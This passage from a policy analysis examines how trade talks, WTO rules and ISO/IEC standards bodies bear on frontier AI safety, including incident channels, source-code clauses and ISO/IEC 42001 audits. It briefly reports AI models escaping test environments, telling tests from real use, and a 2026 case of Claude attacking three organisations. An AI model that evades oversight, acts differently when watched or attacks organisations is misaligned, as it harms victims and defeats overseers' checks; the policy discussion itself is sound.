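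A safety channel that belongs to a trade relationship can also suffer when that relationship does. The extended truce runs out in January (Sedensky, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*), and Greer was still pressing He in early November over rare earths and farm purchases. After Shenzhen, the two presidents still had to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. China has broken off useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022, after then US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, it suspended climate talks with the United States and cancelled several military meetings. If Chinese officials do regard the AI dialogue as something like the climate talks, they may suspend it for a similar reason.

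So far, trade disputes have not disrupted the channel. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, but Xi still called for coordination on AI safety. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to test the détente further.

The two governments left chips out of their September talks, which was sensible if the aim was a quick agreement. If Washington had let Beijing trade safety cooperation for chips, every later dispute over licences would also have become a dispute about the channel, and China would have had a reason to withhold warnings as a bargaining tactic. But leaving chips out also removed the most obvious incentive for China to cooperate. Brookings lists the dialogue's relationship to chip controls among the questions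 the two governments have to address.

The United States and China discussed the AI incident channel in the same talks as tariffs, coal, soybeans and rare earths. The talks provided access to decision-makers, but neither government attached any trade leverage to the channel. The published outcomes include no provision to raise tariffs or stop shipments if one side hides an incident. No one checks whether either government keeps its word, and each decides for itself which incidents are serious enough to report.

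An incident channel may need less enforcement than other safety commitments. If an American model attacks a Chinese ministry, Beijing may trace it, so Washington has a strong interest in reporting the attack first. This incentive applies to incidents that cross the border and that the other side is likely to discover. Neither government has that incentive to report a model that escaped its test environment at home and did no damage abroad, although such near misses would teach the other side's developers the most about losing control.

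The remaining difficulty is that a Chinese official who receives a warning from Bessent's department will know that it comes from people whose main task is to stay ahead of China. In the CNBC interview in which he praised the military understanding, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He insisted that competition would not affect the understanding.

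### What APEC's leaders signed

The APEC summit in Shenzhen gave all APEC members, including the United States and China, a chance to make a joint statement about AI. APEC works by consensus, and in a statement on 19 November its leaders reaffirmed the forum's "voluntary, non-binding" principles (APEC, 2026). Members face no consequences for departing from the text.

The APEC leaders' three paragraphs on innovation deal mostly with growth. They refer to "digital and emerging technologies", and AI appears by name only in the title of the APEC AI Initiative (2026-2030). The leaders endorsed a separate statement on technology, employment and prosperity, but only commended APEC's efforts to advance discussions that include the AI initiative. On risk, they encouraged economies to address data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of technology for malicious purposes. This has some value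 because misuse is one of the main dangers of frontier AI, but the leaders did not mention testing models, reporting incidents or keeping AI under human control in these paragraphs.

EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump told the summit the same day that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged harmful elements that need careful management. Xi, the host, had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. The leaders' text fits Trump's position much better than Xi's, since it favours "market-oriented and innovation-driven approaches" and contains no common rules for AI. The broad phrase "digital and emerging technologies" also let the leaders avoid choosing between "AI" and "super intelligence", though that may not be why they used it.

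Trump opposes global rules, but he agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel with Xi. He seems to object to obligations that many countries write together but accept bilateral arrangements that either government can abandon. That leaves some room for safety measures in bilateral trade talks, but very little in a forum that needs every member's consent.

The leaders did promise to strengthen cooperation on standards and conformity assessment, the tools that supporters of trade venues most want to apply to AI. They put that promise in a paragraph on connectivity, next to paperless customs and business travel cards, and did not connect it to AI.

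## Trade agreements and World Trade Organization rules

A government that breaks a trade agreement can face a formal complaint and eventually retaliatory tariffs, while one that ignores an APEC declaration faces neither. But governments have made little use of these enforcement tools for AI safety. Their commitments on AI in trade agreements are mostly soft, and the firm ones cover matters such as data flows and source code. WTO rules limit what a regulator may demand of foreign products but do not oblige any government to regulate AI.

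### What the AI clauses promise

The China-Mauritius agreement of 2019, the first trade agreement to mention AI, took effect in January 2021. By then Singapore, New Zealand and Chile had signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, a treaty devoted to digital trade. Under its AI clause, which is typical, the parties "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for the trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. In a treaty, "shall" normally creates a duty, but "shall endeavour" creates only a duty to try, and it is hard to prove that a government has not tried.

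The fullest record of such clauses is *TAPED* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, updated September 2026), a public database run from the University of Lucerne. It covers the digital provisions of more than 467 trade agreements concluded since 2000. *Codebook TAPED* (Burri and Vásquez Callo-Müller, 2025) explains how the database separates firm commitments from soft ones. Words like "shall" and "must" count as binding, while "recognise", "promote" and "shall endeavour" do not. A promise to cooperate also counts as non-binding unless the treaty sets a specific framework and time for it.

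Very few trade agreements contain AI clauses, though counts differ with the definition. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) gives a share of 2 per cent based on the Lucerne data, which would be nine or ten agreements. Global Issues' *Shaping AI Rules Through Trade Agreements* (2025) gives a figure of 16 for January 2025, 14 of them from Asia-Pacific economies. Part of the gap may come from the Lucerne coding, which covers AI clauses only in agreements signed after 2021 and so may miss the earliest ones.

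*Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) identifies five agreements in an earlier version of the database. The one between the United Kingdom and Singapore stands out because it also covers technical standards, transparency in algorithms and opportunities to test AI together. Joint testing is close to what AI safety institutes do, and both countries have one, but the agreement does not require them to test together.

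Negotiators have been much firmer about data. Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, scored 16 agreements involving 50 countries on how prominently and how strictly they treat five subjects relevant to AI. Rules that protect cross-border data flows or bar governments from requiring local storage were often binding, while rules on open government data and domestic data infrastructure were weak and scattered. Khorana and Mahate also found that a small group of countries writes the templates and most others adopt them. The five subjects do not include model testing or incident reporting, so an agreement could score highly and contain nothing on frontier safety.

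Trade agreements can include firmer social commitments than this. The WTO notes that more and more of them include provisions to uphold International Labour Organization standards. Negotiators of a labour chapter can cite conventions that many governments have already accepted. Khorana and Mahate observe that AI has no comparable global declaration or binding framework. Negotiators who wanted a binding AI safety clause would therefore have to agree on the safety standard as well as the trade deal, which largely explains why they settle for "endeavour".

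### Do soft clauses change anything?

A soft clause may still matter if people act on it. *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, by Sisto and van der Marel, examines only effects on trade. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, published the study in October 2025.

One study took 137 agreements from the Lucerne database, containing 537 provisions that it classed as AI-related, 60 per cent of them binding. It scored each agreement's depth from 0 to 1 by the number of such provisions. Its trade data covered exports between pairs of countries up to 2020 in AI-intensive sectors, defined as those where the share of European firms using AI in 2021 was at or above the median. It then estimated a gravity model, the standard tool for assessing trade agreements, which controls for anything specific to the exporter or importer in a given year and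 for lasting features of the pair, such as distance and language. The model also gave each pair its own trend, so that growth already under way would not be attributed to the agreement.

Binding provisions at full depth were associated with 13.2 per cent more trade in these sectors, and non-binding ones with 11.8 per cent. Neither estimate is very secure. Both are significant only at the 10 per cent level, meaning that if the provisions had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. Both also lost significance when Sisto and van der Marel added time lags to the model. Another version pooled all sectors, weighted them by AI use, and gave statistically stronger estimates of about 13 per cent for binding provisions and 8.5 per cent for non-binding ones.

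The label "AI-related" is also very broad, covering bans on customs duties for electronic transmissions, data protection rules and intellectual property. The trade data stop in 2020, and the first agreements to name AI took effect only in December 2020 and January 2021, so the study contains almost no evidence on clauses about AI itself.

Evidence that soft rules increase trade does not show that they would make AI safer. Soft rules on data sharing or compatible standards can increase trade because companies gain from following them, so a shared convention may be enough. Developers often lose time and money by following a safety commitment, at least in the short run, so there is less reason to expect them to honour it without enforcement.

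### Source code and safety audits

According to the WTO, 7 per cent of agreements contain the source-code clauses that worried Meltzer, more than three times the share with AI clauses. Source code is the text of a program as its engineers wrote it. Software companies wanted it protected because they feared governments would pass their code to local competitors.

Exceptions to source code protections vary by treaty. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a Pacific trade pact that includes Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. It has no express exception for regulators who want to read the code, so their governments would have to rely on general exceptions, such as those for measures necessary to protect life or health. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement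 (USMCA) protects algorithms as well as code, but lets regulators and courts obtain both for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding" if they guard against disclosure.

Most tests for dangerous capabilities could be done under either treaty, because a tester can ask a model for help with a pathogen and grade the answers without seeing its code. Developers can also let testers question a version of the model with its safeguards removed.

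Audits that examine a model's training or internal workings are more exposed to challenge under source code protections. Some auditors want this access because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues reported. Training code and the software that filters dangerous requests are plainly source code. The status of model weights is less clear. Nobody wrote them as a program, but the USMCA defines an algorithm loosely enough ("a defined sequence of steps") that a developer's lawyers could try to include them. The USMCA exception might not cover these audits, since a company could argue that a law requiring every model to be inspected before sale does not call for a "specific" inspection. The exception also names only regulators and courts, while private auditors do much of the testing of AI models.

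Defenders of these clauses also have a safety argument. Each government office that holds a copy of a developer's code or weights is another place from which it could be stolen, and RAND already considered developers' own protection inadequate. Barring dozens of governments from collecting such files as a condition of market access reduces that risk. Governments could still demand test results, documents and supervised access on the developer's premises, which may be all they need.

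For now the clauses are a minor problem, mainly because few of them apply between a frontier developer's home country and a government that might audit the developer. The United States has accepted such rules with Canada, Mexico and Japan, but not with the EU or the United Kingdom. China is not in the CPTPP, and the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which it has joined, has no such clause.

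The risk lies in agreements that governments have not yet signed, because a clause written for office software could bind AI regulators for decades. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for source-code and data-flow rules in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, and the text that 91 members eventually negotiated contains neither. In *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), the European Parliament asked that EU digital trade agreements preserve the technical access that regulators need to enforce the AI Act, and that independent researchers be able to see source code. The resolution does not bind the Commission's negotiators, but they could meet the first request with a sentence or two.

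### What the WTO asks of a regulator

The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) sets limits on product rules, standards and test procedures. Da Fonseca Azevedo argues that governments should try applying these rules to AI before writing new ones. She points out that the WTO has 166 members, a system for settling disputes, and binding rules, whereas most AI bodies have only principles. The agreement places five main duties on a government that regulates a product.

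- It must treat foreign products no worse than similar domestic ones.
- It must pursue a legitimate objective. The agreement lists national security, the prevention of deceptive practices, and the protection of health, safety and the environment, and the list is open-ended.
- It must not restrict trade more than that objective requires, taking into account the risks of failing to achieve it.
- It must use relevant international standards as a basis for its rules, unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate.
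- If no such standard exists, or if the rule departs from one, and the rule may significantly affect trade, it must notify other members of the draft early enough for them to comment.

If a product rule follows an international standard and serves a listed objective, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though they can try to rebut that presumption. It does not extend to test procedures.

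### A dangerous-capability test, step by step

Suppose a country with no frontier developer of its own adopts a law requiring foreign frontier models to pass a government test before anyone may sell access to them. The test must show that a model cannot give a novice useful help in making a biological weapon. An American developer objects, and the US government complains to the WTO.

If the law tested only foreign models, a comparable model later built by a local company would escape the test, and the law would openly discriminate. This is the easiest complaint to avoid, and the country should do so by applying the test to every model above a certain capability. It would still need a good reason for the threshold it chose. The United States banned clove cigarettes but not menthol ones, and in 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that this discriminated against Indonesia, which made the clove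 cigarettes, in favour of American menthol brands.

The TBT agreement covers only goods, so it applies to the model only if the model is a good rather than a service. Services come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS).

| How customers get the model | Rules that probably apply | What the country owes |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a robot or phone | Goods rules, including the TBT agreement | All five duties |
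| As a downloaded file of weights | Disputed | Depends on whether a file counts as a good |
| Over the internet, from the developer's servers | GATS | Equal treatment of suppliers from all WTO members, and market access only where it has promised it |

Most customers reach frontier models over the internet, and a country probably has a good deal of freedom to regulate services supplied this way. In the services sectors that use AI most, the WTO found that only 20 per cent of members have fully committed to allowing foreign competition and 23 per cent have partly done so. A country that has made no such commitment could require a safety test, or even ban a model, as long as it treated American and Chinese suppliers alike.

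A country that has opened the sector faces a harder case, like the one Antigua brought against the United States over online gambling. In 2005 the Appellate Body held that an American ban on remote betting broke a promise to open the market. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because its law seemed to let domestic companies take remote bets on horse races. A government that tested foreign chatbots but not similar domestic ones could lose for the same reason.

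Washington would do better to argue that the model is a good, which the country might find hard to dispute if it had already notified its law as a product rule. The law would then have to meet the TBT agreement's definitions. WTO judges treat a measure as a technical regulation if it is compulsory and lays down characteristics of an identifiable product. An inability to help with weapons looks like such a characteristic, but rules about how a developer organises its staff or records its decisions would be harder to fit in. The test is probably a conformity assessment procedure, a term that a panel read broadly in a recent dispute between Malaysia and the EU over palm oil.

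The objective would be hard to dispute, since preventing biological attacks is a matter of both safety and national security. The main disagreement would be over necessity. WTO judges weigh how much a measure contributes to its aim, how much it restricts trade and how grave the consequences of failure would be, then ask whether a milder alternative would work as well. The United States could propose that the country instead accept test results from an American or British safety institute, or monitor the model after release. It could also argue against the test by citing Bengio and colleagues, who found that pre-release results do not reliably predict risk after release. If anyone could download an equally capable model for free, it could add that a test before sale achieves little.

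The country has a good defense. Its measure need not solve the problem alone. Australia successfully defended plain cigarette packaging as one part of a wider tobacco policy, even though the complaining countries disputed that it reduced smoking. The harm here would also be far greater than in almost any earlier case. Accepting foreign test results is a real alternative only if the foreign institute runs an equally strict test and shares the details. If such an institute exists, the country should accept its certificate, because that is cheaper and refusing would be the weakest part of its case before a panel.

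International standards would not help either side much. By August 2024, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI had published 31 standards, on subjects such as terminology, risk management and how organisations govern their AI. None of those that da Fonseca Azevedo describes sets a threshold for biological capabilities, so the country could write its own. A summit declaration probably wouldn't count as an international standard. In the plain packaging case, the panel refused to treat guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco convention as one, partly because they were not a document with product requirements "for common and repeated use".

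If standards bodies agreed on a weak test for frontier AI, a country that wanted a stricter one could be worse off than if no international standard existed. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), it would have to base its rules on the weak test or show why that test was inadequate. The agreement mentions "fundamental technological problems" as one possible reason, but WTO judges have not yet interpreted that phrase. The agreement also does not list the bodies whose standards count, so governments can promote competing standards in whichever body suits them.

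The country would be unwise to rest its case on the security exception. WTO members may take action that they consider necessary to protect essential security interests, but for ordinary goods and services the exception applies mainly in war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019, in a dispute between Russia and Ukraine, the first panel to examine the exception decided that judges may check whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 other panels rejected American security defences of steel tariffs and of labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The United States insists that each government judges its own security, so it would find it awkward to deny that right to others. But a chatbot that might help a terrorist is not obviously an emergency between states, and the country can argue national security as an ordinary legitimate objective without the exception.

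Finally, the government must notify other WTO members of the draft rule. The TBT Committee, where members discuss such rules, recommends allowing at least 60 days for comments, and members normally leave another six months between publishing a final rule and enforcing it. Frontier developers may release a new model in that time. A government that discovers an urgent threat to safety or security can act first and notify afterwards.

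### AI measures in the TBT Committee

The best real example is the EU's AI Act. The EU notified its draft in November 2021 and described the requirements as the minimum necessary to protect safety and fundamental rights. In March 2022 China raised a formal concern, asking the EU to narrow its definition of an AI system and to drop market inspectors' power to see source code. The EU replied that inspectors needed this power to check high-risk systems and would have to make a reasoned request to use it. Later that year and during 2023, China also objected to the conformity assessments and the size of the fines. The EU defended its text each time, and the final Act includes the power to see source code.

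Other governments have also notified the committee of AI measures, but they classify them differently. The EU filed its AI Act under information technology, while Kenya filed a code of practice for AI applications under electrical machinery. Da Fonseca Azevedo estimates that by July 2024 members had notified about 500 measures on digital products, from drones to medical software, and raised concerns about 51 of them. She sorted the measures by hand and warns that the figures may be imprecise.

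The trade concerns that the WTO links to AI are mostly about hardware. It counted 71 concerns about chips, wafers, gallium and similar goods, 38 of them in the Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) Committee. In the services council, which would handle AI models accessed over the internet, members had raised only six concerns about the digital economy as a whole. Governments often cited national security in these cases, which made them harder to settle by discussion. The pattern continued in June 2026, when China criticized the EU's revised Cybersecurity Act in the services council because it would single out countries on the basis of "non-technical risks" (Kanth, *WTO*, Third World Network, 2026).

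Based on the minutes, Da Fonseca Azevedo calls the TBT Committee's discussions superficial. Members raise the right subjects, such as definitions, opacity and access to code, but do not work through technical solutions. They settle many concerns in private, so outsiders cannot tell what one side gave up. In 2025 the committee held a thematic session on emerging technologies, including AI, according to Business and Maritime West Africa. The European Parliament wants the WTO to create a working group on AI.

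The notification procedure may be the most useful thing the WTO offers to AI safety. A government planning to require a capability test has to publish its draft rule, state its reasons and answer questions from the countries where the developers are based. Other regulators can copy the draft. The procedure also survives changes of government because it is set by a treaty and administered by a permanent secretariat. It would work better for AI if members notified the WTO of services rules as readily as product rules, since a government could now easily regulate the most important models without telling the WTO.

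### What a ruling is worth

Very few TBT concerns become formal disputes. By July 2024, members had submitted 54,643 notifications and raised 835 concerns, but only 11 disputes had followed. Disputes that are litigated start with a panel, whose report takes effect unless one side appeals. Appeals go to the Appellate Body, which needs three members to hear a case. It has been unable to take new cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked new appointments for years, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers.

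A government that loses before a WTO panel can stop the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot hear it. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void." The winner then cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate. The United States appealed the steel and Hong Kong rulings this way.

More than 50 WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. A Chinese case against the EU's AI Act could therefore still end in a binding decision, but an American case might not, because the United States has not joined the agreement.

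Even a final ruling has limited consequences for the loser, which must change its measure but owes nothing for past harm. If it refuses, the winner may raise tariffs or suspend other obligations up to the value of the trade it is losing. In the gambling case, Antigua won permission to retaliate against the United States by up to $21 million a year. That put little pressure on the United States, and the American market stayed closed to Antigua's betting sites.

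The lack of a working appeal system has some advantages for AI safety. WTO members can bring a case against a country for testing models too strictly, but not for failing to test them, so the dispute system can only remove safety rules. A regulator with a defensible test faces less risk from it now than in 2018.

But the country in the example might miss WTO dispute settlement. A panel would at least have judged its test on the evidence, and a final ruling in its favour would have made American retaliation unlawful. Now the United States can skip the WTO, call the test an unjustified digital trade barrier and threaten tariffs. The country would then have to decide how much export trade it was willing to lose to keep the test.

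## International standards bodies

A country that tests frontier models for biological risk could defend its test more easily at the WTO if the test followed an international standard, but nobody has written one. SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI, is the most likely to do so. It first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025 it had published 40 documents and had 61 more in progress (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*, 2025). Its members are national standards bodies, one per country; 49 vote and 26 observe.

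### From proposal to publication

ISO/IEC (2026) sets out the procedure in the directives that both organisations' committees follow.

1. **Proposal.** A national body, or one of a few other organisations with that right, proposes a project. Voting members normally have 12 weeks to decide. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five members must also promise experts.
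2. **Drafting.** The experts form a working group and write until they agree on a text.
3. **Committee comments.** Member countries comment on the draft for at least eight weeks. The chair then judges whether there is consensus, which means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance. It does not mean unanimity.
4. **National votes.** Every national body has 12 weeks to vote on the next draft. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If it then needs technical changes, a final six-week vote follows under the same thresholds.
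5. **Publication.** The text comes out within six weeks.

Comments and votes alone take 38 weeks on this schedule. A committee can skip some steps to save time, but most use the time for drafting, and a project typically takes three years. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. In October 2024, *Opening Plenary Report* (Filip, 2024) listed two projects of SC 42's trustworthiness group that needed to move to a 36-month schedule, one from 24 months and the other from 18.

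In June 2026, SC 42's amendments to add generative AI to its two basic standards, on terminology and machine learning, had still not passed the national votes. A project that began when OpenAI released ChatGPT and took the full 36 months allowed would have finished at the end of November 2025.

Company staff do much of the drafting. ISO describes working-group members as independent experts who do not represent their countries, but someone has to pay for them to attend three years of meetings, and AI companies have the money and the motive. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, is helping to write two of the committee's testing standards, and two related standards cite its benchmarks as examples. SC 42 has listed involving consumers and wider society among its challenges. Developers know the most about testing their own models, so a committee without them would write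 worse tests. But their influence becomes a problem when a committee has to decide how much danger is acceptable, because that is a political choice. Consumer advocates who distrusted the EU-US council's definitions would have more reason to distrust such a decision.

National votes are a check on the drafters, but a weak one for countries that took no part in the drafting. A third of SC 42's member countries are developing nations, but South Africa and China held only one each of the 19 leadership posts in the 2025 business plan, while the United States and Ireland held four each. Ireland's share suggests that small countries can have influence if they pay people to do the work. Few African countries do so. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee, Nigeria and South Africa were the only African countries at its May 2026 meeting.

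Governments also compete for influence. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies that set AI rules and standards. Neither the United States nor China can pass or block a text alone, because a text needs 33 votes if all 49 voting members take part. In October 2024, Germany and the United Kingdom objected to a proposed template for documenting the ethical implications of AI (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). A project with almost the same title had reached the committee stage by June 2026.

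### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks

SC 42's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes its main requirements. An organisation must assess its risks, consider the effects of its systems on people and society, choose from 38 controls under nine objectives, and justify any control it leaves out.

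ISO 42001 certification has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework*. In the first, which usually takes a day or two, the auditor reads policies and documents to see whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and collects evidence that the controls operate. A certificate lasts three years. The auditor returns each year for a shorter check, often of a sample of the controls, according to the Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

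Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that Schellman Compliance, an accredited American certifier, had certified its management system. If such a developer has promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons, the auditor can check that somebody is responsible for the tests, that staff ran them, and that managers acted on the results. The auditor does not run the tests. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not set a score above which a model is too dangerous, because each organisation chooses its own risk criteria. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise says that a certificate attests to an audited process and does not show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

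Anthropic's certificate would normally run until January 2028, so it should have been in force when Claude attacked three organisations in the summer of 2026. The attacks do not prove that the audit was careless. At the next annual visit, an auditor would check whether Anthropic had followed its incident procedure and corrected what went wrong. If it had, it could keep the certificate.

A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), bars certifiers from advising the clients they certify on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, though the client still chooses and pays the certifier. Certifiers must also carry insurance or an equivalent in proportion to the client's turnover, which could be expensive when the client is a frontier developer.

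Even so, the audit could help frontier safety if auditors treated a developer's published safety promises as part of its management system. They would then be checking whether the developer keeps those promises, which few outsiders do. It is too early to know how often this happens, because accredited certification began only in 2024 and 2025, and *LAAF* (2026) notes that evidence on adoption is limited.

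### Standards projects on frontier risks

As of June 2026, no title on ISO's list of SC 42 standards and projects mentions frontier models, AI agents, safety thresholds or model weights. Several projects cover closely related subjects, and a few others are under way elsewhere.

| Subject | Nearest project | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | ISO/IEC 42119-7 on red teaming and 42119-8 on testing generative AI | Early drafting (June) |
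| Safety thresholds | US project INCITS 594202x on frontier AI risks | Call for participants (June) |
| Agents | ISO 26983 on agent trustworthiness, in the blockchain committee | Proposal vote due to close on 30 October |
| Weight security | ISO/IEC 26160 on security evaluation of AI functions | Early drafting (June) |
| Incident reports | ISO/IEC 25870 on what data a report should include | Early drafting (June) |
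| Human oversight | ISO/IEC 42105, guidance | Final draft (June) |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 on what AI systems record | Final draft (June) |

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. A common method would help governments compare results, even if it covered only ordinary failures. Singapore proposed the companion standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would also cover benchmarks, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Neither standard's title mentions dangerous capabilities, so whether the standards cover weapons or hacking depends on the experts who take part.

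Thresholds are harder to standardize because the science is unsettled. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that companies set their own thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, and a model that reaches a certain capability triggers extra assessment and safeguards. A threshold usually depends on how much a model adds to what people could already do. How to choose that baseline remains an open question, according to the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A committee that set a number now would probably be guessing, and the WTO's preference for international standards could give a bad guess legal weight in other countries.

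The American project is the most direct attempt so far. In *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI, the US member of ISO, announced a framework for managing the risks unique to frontier AI, including biological and cyber threats. The Frontier Model Forum's director endorsed it. SC 42 has no equivalent project. The 2025 plan of its group on computational approaches placed a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most tasks) five or more years away.

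The security project would do little to prevent the theft of model weights. ISO's summary describes notes for applying the Common Criteria, a long-standing scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, to AI functions. A developer can certify its general information security under another standard, ISO/IEC 27001, and treat weights like any other valuable file, but this certificate does not prove that the developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

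Other bodies fill some gaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that houses the American AI safety institute, writes "zero drafts", early texts that give standards bodies a starting point. One covers testing and evaluation, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) urged NIST to highlight how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of advanced models. NIST also launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, works more on networks and on telling real media from fake. IEEE, the engineers' association, is better known for standards on ethical design and transparency.

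China has gone further than SC 42 by adopting a national standard that grades what a model produces. The standard, GB/T 45654, has been in force since November 2025 and covers the security of generative AI services. Under the 2024 technical document that preceded it, providers had to put at least 1,000 test questions to a model and get acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent. That is far more precise than anything in ISO/IEC 42001. However, the questions mostly concern forbidden content, including political content, and other countries would not accept that as a measure of safety. China's national AI safety framework discusses weapons misuse and loss of control, but it is general guidance without a pass mark.

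### Cihon's argument, seven years on

Peter Cihon made the original case for using these bodies in *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He reasoned that AI safety requires laboratories in rival countries to adopt similar practices, and that standards bodies already have ways to reach agreement among rivals and spread the result. He pointed to cybersecurity, where international standards had carried practices to nearly 160 countries, and to nuclear energy and self-driving cars. He expected market incentives, regulation and trade rules to provide some enforcement. He also thought standards could build a culture of safety by bringing researchers into wider networks and making good practice routine.

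ISO and IEC were mostly writing standards to help markets work, and IEEE was writing about ethics. Cihon also warned that both efforts might miss safety in fundamental research. The leading AI laboratories that cared about it were absent from the committees, and he urged them to join.

The warning has proved the most accurate. SC 42 grew from a handful of projects to about a hundred, published or active, without starting one on the most dangerous capabilities. The laboratories did get involved, but late and largely through their own Frontier Model Forum.

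He was right about the spread of the text. India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged in July 2024, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2024). It has since become a European standard, which Slovenia published in 2026 (SIST, *Information technology*, 2026). American, Chinese and Russian delegates still attend the same meetings of the parent committee, which is rare in AI diplomacy and supports his belief that standards bodies can keep rivals working on common texts.

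Frontier safety practices spread outside the standards bodies. Developers adopted capability thresholds by copying one another's frameworks, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. No international standard existed at the time. This is consistent with Cihon's advice that laboratories develop safety practices in parallel and bring them to standards bodies later, as the American project may now do. It also suggests that the bodies are better at spreading settled practices than at inventing them. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* proposes shortening the delay between practice and standard by having the institutes, which employ people who test frontier models, contribute to the standards.

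### How a voluntary standard gains force

In the EU, voluntary AI standards can gain legal force as harmonised standards under the AI Act. American states have tied AI standards to law more loosely. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards into it. A developer that uses very few standards could still comply if it explained this. Texas gives companies a defence if they find and fix a violation through internal review while following NIST's risk framework or another recognised one. Colorado's AI act, as passed in 2024, listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that would help a company defend itself, but legislators postponed the law before it took effect.

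Government purchasing could put more pressure on companies, because governments are large customers. *Global AI Governance Overview* notes that companies can use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to meet procurement requirements, and IEEE published a standard for buying AI systems in 2025. The clearest case involving frontier models is President Trump's July 2025 order requiring federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order shows that a large buyer can set conditions on how a model behaves, but also that it may prefer to write them itself instead of relying on standards bodies.

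Companies already use the certificate in private contracts. Microsoft's supplier programme accepts it as evidence from companies whose services involve AI. The standard also affects an organisation's suppliers. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, auditors look for contracts that let the organisation audit its AI providers and require them to report incidents. A bank may get such terms from a small software company, but it will find them much harder to get from one of the few developers whose models it cannot do without.

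Insurance is the newest route. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched in 2025 with AIUC-1, its own private standard for AI agents, which no national body voted on. The company has agents tested against the standard and arranges cover for those that pass, so a safer agent should cost less to insure. Insurance suits frequent, modest losses, such as when a customer-service agent promises the wrong refund, but insurers have little data on catastrophes and could not pay for the worst of them.

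### The Seoul summit and after

ISO, IEC and the ITU held the first International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. More than 300 people from 65 countries were due to attend, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025) reported that attendance was by personal invitation. The Council of Europe listed the WTO and the World Bank among the organisations present.

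The three organisations issued a Seoul Statement with four commitments. According to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025), the first two were to bring social as well as technical questions into standards and to deepen understanding of how standards affect human rights. Both respond to the valid criticism that engineers dominate standards committees. The statement's aims include safety as one of six qualities of a desirable digital future, along with openness and fairness.

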